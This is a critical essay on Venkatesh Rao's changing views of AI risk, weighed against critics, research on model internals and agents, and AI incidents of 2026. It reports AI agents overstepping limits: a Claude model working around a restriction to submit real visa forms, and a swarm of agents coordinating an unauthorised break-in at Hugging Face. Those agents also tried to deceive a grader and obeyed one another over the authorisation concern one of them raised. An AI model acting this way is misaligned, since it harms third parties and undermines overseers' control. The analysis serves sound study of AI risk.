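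Rao's critics also left gaps in their arguments. Byrnes listed things that a fast, copyable mind would have, but didn't explain how it would come to control factories, armies and food supplies, where Rao expects real-world obstacles. Exact copies would also share blind spots, so a million of them could make the same mistake at once. The other commenter moved from a computer attack, which needed nothing new, to technologies that nobody had built. That commenter also said that safety researchers could explain their technical problem without the word "intelligence", but gave no such explanation, and two readers asked where to find one.

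Rao and his critics were partly arguing about different things. Rao asks whether AI poses a new kind of danger, and he wouldn't count a faster version of a hacker's attack as one. His critics ask how bad the damage could get and whether anyone could recover, which matters more to anybody deciding what precautions to take.

### The case for "normal technology"

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a conclusion similar to Rao's without any premise about consciousness. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new tool and rearrange their work around it. They also make a narrower version of the saturation claim, suggesting that trained people are already near the limit of what anyone could achieve in forecasting world events and in persuasion,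 because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. That claim is easier to test than one about agency in general, because researchers can run a forecasting tournament.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, argues that the framework holds unless the pattern breaks in the future, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Rao made no such exception in 2022, when he put a special alignment problem in the same category as ghosts.

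The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes the opposing view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He writes that many people in AI safety think self-improvement is only a few years away, that it will quickly produce superintelligence, and that the world will change very soon afterwards, perhaps by a century's worth of technology in a decade. If they are right, AI would develop too fast for the comparison with electricity to hold, because institutions would have no time to learn from one generation of systems before the next arrived.

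The blogger theahura (2026) replies more bluntly to the normal-technology view in *AI is not a normal technology*, reducing the dispute to whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it can do everything a human can do, only better. The argument doesn't depend on AI having consciousness or even goals. No earlier machine could replace people at every task, including managing the machines. theahura hasn't heard a good reason why AI should stop short of this, and suggests closing any remaining gap by paying enough people to be recorded doing the job, then training on the recordings.

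The burden of proof has shifted, as theahura says, but that reply doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. A machine trained on recordings of people at work learns how people do the job, which isn't obviously enough to make it better than they are. And even if a system could do every job, hospitals, courts and power companies might take years to allow its use. The reply is a stronger objection to Rao, because it describes a difference between AI and all other technologies without using any of his pseudo-traits.

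### Rao on pacing and the safety movement in 2026

By September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were talking about slowing down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and promised to match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In *Pacing the frontier*, published on 12 September, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) was struck by this because the two men rarely agree. The next day Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), which the technology publisher O'Reilly reprinted nine days later. In the title, he presents pacing as something that people who want faster progress should support. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about not rushing.

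Pacing is different from a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, defines it as choosing how fast AI development goes, faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't, but adds that nobody yet knows how to do this. Rao can favour pacing in this sense without giving up anything he said in 2022. Drug regulators make companies test a medicine on a few people before selling it to millions, and that is ordinary risk management. He would depart from his 2022 position if he wanted to slow down because AI might escape human control in a way that no other technology could, but the slogan about smoothness doesn't imply that.

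Pacing is more in tension with his 2021 essay on borrowed time, where he thought that slowing machines to the speed of human institutions would defeat their purpose. But he was writing about how fast machines make decisions, whereas pacing concerns how fast companies build new ones.

People who believe in a special danger tend to find pacing too weak. When Amodei returned to the subject at the end of November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

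Rao was still not worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. *Cognitive Mercantilism* (Rao, 2026), published on 25 October, compares "AI panic" to the economic thinking that came before capitalism. Mercantilists thought of wealth as a fixed stock of land and precious metal, which one country could gain only at another's expense, and they didn't realize that people could create more of it. The comparison fits the fear that machines will leave nothing for people to do, but it is less useful against the fear of an agent whose goals conflict with ours, because some conflicts do have a loser.

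Rao's attitude to the safety movement has changed more than his view of the risk. In 2022 he did not think the divide was particularly important to bridge. In *EA Safety*, an essay of 17 September, Rao (2026) says that he and the rationalists used to regard each other as mostly harmless, but that they have become too powerful to ignore. He counts many of them as friends, and says that for years he kept most of his disagreements with them to private conversation and mild public teasing. He now thinks their influence needs checks and balances. He calls the whole network the "EA formation", which includes effective altruism, rationalism, research on AI safety and governance, and parts of the AI industry itself. The essay's subtitle, "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems", treats AI safety as a problem in its own right, though he had always accepted a practical version of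 it.

Rao thinks the movement combines very abstract moral reasoning, based on little observation, with a strong urge to act on the results, though he doesn't accuse it of bad intentions. He says its members are good at expressing doubt within a model, such as by lowering a probability from 80% to 60%, but bad at doubting the model itself. They seldom ask who decided what counts as valuable, or whether another culture or discipline might see something their framework can't represent. When two goods can't be measured on the same scale, they look for a better analysis, while he would take the difficulty as a sign that the analysis has reached its limits.

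This is a fair warning about any group that makes numerical estimates about the end of the world. But the same doubt applies to Rao's own model. He had no measurements to support his claim that humans are near the ceiling of useful intelligence, and he compared arguing with his critics to arguing with creationists. If nobody's framework is reliable, his assurance that the risks are ordinary is less reliable too. Engineers who don't trust a model usually add a larger margin of safety.

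Rao criticized Microsoft as well as the safety movement that month. Microsoft had published a long statement of "humanist" AI principles, which begins from the premise that people matter more than AI. Reece (2026) liked what he had read of it and interpreted it as rejecting the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. On 19 September Rao published "Humanism without (All) Humans", in whose subtitle he accuses "Microsoft Humanism" of putting corporate power behind "an overweening class of bad AI philosophies".

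## What AI systems have done since 2022, and how Rao reads it

Rao's argument about AI is mostly about words, but it includes three testable claims about machines. He said that training on internet text gives a model no sense of space and can't produce a highly capable agent. In the comments under the essay, he added the saturation claim, that more computing power soon stops making an agent more powerful in the world.

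### Maps inside language models

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested something close to Rao's claim about space in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They fed place names to Llama 2, a family of text-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and recorded the numbers inside the network as it processed each name. They then fitted a very simple formula, called a linear probe, to translate those numbers into coordinates:

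$$(\text{latitude}, \text{longitude}) = Wa + b$$

Here $a$ is the list of internal numbers. The researchers chose $W$ and $b$ to fit some of the places, then tried the formula on the others. The predicted positions formed a recognisable map of the world. In the largest model, the formula accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in position worldwide, but well under half within New York City. The same method recovered dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

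A probe shows that information is present in a model but doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained the probe on true coordinates. When they left a whole country out of the training data, the probe tended to place it in roughly the right direction from everywhere else but not in the right spot.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether a model uses its representation of space, though for a much smaller kind of space. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives chunks of text with no picture of the page, so it has to count the characters so far, infer the width of the line, and work out whether the next word will fit. The researchers found the running count laid out along a curve inside the network, and when they altered the count, the model's line breaks changed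 too. This is one narrow skill in one small model, and a line of text is much simpler than a street, but the model did learn a working sense of distance from text.

None of this shows that there is something it is like to be Llama 2. Rao could accept every result and still say that a map isn't an experience of a place. But he also used the missing space to explain why a text-trained model couldn't act effectively, and a map may be enough for effective action.

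### Capable agents, and how developers train them

Rao wrote that the scraped internet could not support "'super' agent-like behaviors of any sort". To measure how long a task AI agents can handle, the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeded half the time (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). The best model in March 2025 managed tasks that took people about an hour. By the end of 2026, the strongest agents were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most such tests use self-contained tasks that a program can score, which leaves out much of what makes real jobs hard, such as finding out what the customer wants.

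This progress doesn't quite refute Rao, though, because he was talking about training on scraped text and images, and developers now also train models by having them act. In a typical exercise, the model gets a copy of a software project with a bug. It issues a command, reads the output, and tries something else. At the end, a program checks whether the bug is gone, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the sequences of actions that worked. Developers repeat this across many tasks, including browsing websites.

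If text was enough to produce capable agents, Rao was wrong about text. If practice in interactive environments supplied what was missing, he was right that text alone wouldn't do, but this defense is awkward because the route he thought more promising is now in ordinary use. In the last part of his essay, he described how somebody might build a machine with a coherent alignment problem. They would structure its training so that it had a world to discover and could develop an "I", then increase its abilities and see whether it became hostile or indifferent to people. He said a robot body was only one way to do this. He even allowed that there might be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, because playing against itself gave it a small, impoverished world.

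A computer system is a richer world than a Go board. Files stay where the agent puts them, commands have consequences, and what the agent types is clearly distinct from what the system returns. An agent's picture of a project can also be out of date, unlike a Go program's picture of the board. By Rao's standard, models trained this way may have met part of his condition for an alignment problem that deserves special attention, though he hasn't drawn this inference himself. He could object that computer output isn't the rich sensory data he asked for, and that a machine with an "I" might still never turn against anyone.

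### Proteins and the saturation claim

The saturation claim is harder to test. Machines have surpassed people at particular jobs, and Rao gives an example in *Why mediocrity seems to be the key to innovation*, a podcast interview with Sheffield. He says DeepMind's protein model raised the share of proteins with a plausible known structure from around 3% to nearly 100%.

He doesn't think such feats amount to general superiority. Computers have beaten people at arithmetic for 70 years, he says, and nobody expects an aeroplane to be good at philosophy because it is faster than a runner. On other tasks, he expects AI to do slightly better than people in some cases and to level off at a mediocre, below-human standard in others.

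That may be right, but the protein example fits his view poorly. It concerns the physical world rather than a board game, and people working without the model fell far short of what was possible. A system can also be mediocre at a job today without being near any permanent limit, as Rao's own advice about aeroplanes and sceptics in the same interview implies.

Still, success with proteins doesn't test Rao's claim. Testing it would require giving the same system 10 or 100 times as much computing power and measuring how much more it achieved in the world, in profits, elections or battles. Predicting a protein's shape doesn't require winning anyone's consent or defeating an opponent. How near humans are to the top of Rao's curve is still an open question.

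### Claude and the visa forms

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy wouldn't open, so the model went to the State Department's site and submitted the real form. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department didn't process any of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported that in most of the incidents, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

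Somebody who agrees with Rao could call this ordinary engineering. The test setup was faulty, and the company found the fault, told the authorities and removed the connection that had allowed the incident. Hoefer reports that the White House then told AI developers to disclose such incidents immediately, and federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling them. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) also treats recent testing failures at the leading labs as ordinary engineering problems. He blames faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and denies that the models outsmarted the people in charge of them.

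People who fear AI would point out that when the setup failed, the model used the live site without being told to. A bridge does not find traffic elsewhere when its test rig breaks. Using the live site let the model carry on with its task, and in the standard argument, this is how a dull goal causes trouble. They could add that such behaviour is easy to miss. OpenAI had a worse incident that summer, when models under evaluation broke into another AI company's systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say that other developers then quickly identified similar incidents of their own, which nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

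The visa case is weak evidence of plotting. The model seems to have been trying to do its job, but did it badly. The case is better evidence against the idea that talk of machines having goals is meaningless, because the easiest way to explain why the model ended up on the State Department's website is to say what it was trying to achieve.

### A person made of text

Rao's account of these systems has changed more than his conclusion. *Text is All You Need* (18 February 2023) responded to Sydney, the erratic personality of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which Rao had read about but not tried. He defines personhood narrowly, as whatever gets another person to treat something as a person, without irony, and to feel treated as one in return. He excludes the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character talks to in *Cast Away* because the character could stop pretending, whereas some of Sydney's users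 apparently couldn't stop treating it as a person.

This surprised him. He had thought that Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced that a chatbot was sentient, was either an outlier or playing an elaborate joke. He now concluded that personhood needs no body, consciousness or grasp of physics, only a large amount of processed text. He compares a chatbot to David Suchet playing Hercule Poirot so skilfully that the audience forgets Poirot is a written character.

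Six months earlier, Rao had described recognising other minds as something a child learns through contact with the real world. Now he thought a machine could become one mind among others without that contact. He still called the alignment debate "not even wrong", and he still thought a machine needed a body, but for a new reason. He said that text can't supply doubt, because doubting means realising that one's words may not match the world. He found Sydney's expressions of doubt unconvincing, comparing them to a colour-blind person's clever descriptions of colours, and thought its lack of real doubt explained why it kept drifting into confident paranoia.

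A reader replied that developers could probably make a chatbot fairly easily that convinced people it was full of doubt. That would make Rao's test hard to apply, since he had already discounted what chatbots say. Behaviour is a better guide. When a coding agent runs a test, finds that the program doesn't do what the agent had assumed, and changes its plan, it has in practice dealt with a mismatch between words and world, though this doesn't show whether it feels uncertain.

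Rao sounds more open-minded in his interview with Sheffield. He still doubts superintelligence and even general intelligence, which he thinks people believe in partly because of IQ statistics. He endorses Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology, which dates the conversation to 2025 or later. But he says that anyone listing what AI can't do should add the word "yet". He criticizes people who use abstract theories to prove that AI can never do some particular thing, and compares them to those who said heavier-than-air flight was impossible. This is good advice, and it applies to his own essay, which argued from a theory of experience that text-trained models could never become powerful agents.

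In the same interview, Rao says that embodiment is further along than people realise. When he rode in a Waymo, a self-driving taxi, he felt it had an "organic embodied presence" unlike a chatbot's. He expects exciting results once engineers combine language models with robot bodies and training by trial and error. He doesn't mention that in 2022 he thought a coherent alignment problem might begin with this combination.

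### The swarm at OpenAI

The next test of Rao's view was the OpenAI incident, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rao wrote about it on 31 August 2026 in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* (Rao, 2026), relying on METR's independent investigation for its scale. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. They assigned one another work and developed their own rules for approving or stopping it. One agent identified attacking Hugging Face as unauthorised harm, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. The essay appeared in a section of the newsletter that Rao describes as AI-assisted, so some of the phrasing may not be his.

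Its title comes from James Thurber's daydreamer Walter Mitty, who drives past a hospital and imagines that he is a great surgeon. Rao calls it "the Mitty effect" when a real cue sets off a familiar story and people mistake the story's details for evidence. The agents made the same mistake. After reading a paper about their benchmark, they decided that a hidden grader would check how they got each answer and reject any obtained the wrong way. The grader did not check their methods, but they put a great deal of work into deceiving it. This fits Rao's 2023 complaint about missing doubt surprisingly well, although some agents did run experiments to learn more about their situation.

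He thinks the human commentators did it too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of civilisations, with leaders, deaths and sacrifices. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) passes on a similar objection from the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who still agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. Rao also criticises Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely. Mowshowitz treated the agents' mistake about the grader as a sign of sophisticated reasoning, because a well-designed test would have had such a grader. Rao says that if a correct guess and a wrong one both confirm a theory, we can't use the incident to test the theory. Rao's criticism is fair. METR had a similar problem when it used AI agents to analyse the records. It found that they often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent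 they were studying.

But Rao disagrees with people who see only bad security. He says the weaknesses the agents exploited were ordinary, but the organisation that grew up around them was unusual. He cites METR's judgement that comparable agents working alone would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones. That also bears on the saturation claim, since it suggests that many agents together can make up for what one agent lacks. Rao suggests repairing the security, giving a large group of agents a safe place to share notes, and seeing whether they organise themselves again. If they do, he says, bad security accounts for the agents' escape but not for their organisation.

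He separates three kinds of autonomy. He thinks the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown them inventing an ultimate goal of their own. In 2022, he listed "intentionality" as a pseudo-trait and wanted his opponents to establish that a machine had experiences before they discussed its powers. Here he credits machines with planning while leaving open whether they feel anything. He even says the central danger is settling on a story too early, rather than anthropomorphism as such. That is a large change, and he now talks much more like careful safety researchers.

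The missing ultimate goal is less clearly reassuring. In the standard argument, a machine can do harm while pursuing a goal it got from training or from an assigned task. The people at Hugging Face had much the same problem whether or not the agents had set the goal themselves.

### Mitochondria and farmers

Two weeks later, in *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, Rao (2026) compared the arrival of AI to the origin of complex cells about two billion years ago. An ancient cell formed a permanent partnership with a bacterium, which became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies the cell with energy. Much of the genetic material ended up in a separate nucleus. In Rao's comparison, humans are the mitochondria and AI is the nucleus.

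Rao still thinks "super" and "general" are ill-posed adjectives, and likens them to the epicycles that astronomers once added to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe. But he has changed his mind about the training data. In 2022 he saw the internet as a junk-heap that wasn't about anything, whereas he now sees it as a planetary accumulation of human culture in which AI developed. He therefore considers AI entangled with human life and hardly an alien arrival.

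Rao says the comparison is neither good news nor bad. It is odd for somebody who considers AI a normal technology, since people don't think of other normal technologies, such as bridges, as the nucleus of civilisation. It also wouldn't comfort people who worry about losing control, because the ancestors of mitochondria lived independently, while mitochondria have lost most of their genes, many of them to the nucleus, and can't survive outside the cell.

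In his more cheerful October essay on "cognitive mercantilism," Rao argues that people treat intelligence as mercantilists treated gold, as a scarce substance to hoard, and assume that the masses can't be trusted with it. He counters with the history of farming. Most people once worked the land, and they didn't become useless when better methods made that unnecessary. Rao can barely keep a houseplant alive, yet he eats better than any early modern peasant. He thinks most people may similarly come to enjoy a great deal of intelligence without producing much of it.

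This argument requires "intelligence" to be something that an economy can produce in quantity and people can consume, a more definite concept than Rao would once have accepted. The farming comparison is also imperfect. Displaced farm workers found other jobs because machines couldn't yet do them, and AI may leave fewer such jobs. Food also doesn't act on its own, whereas an AI agent can go looking for a live website when the practice copy fails to load.
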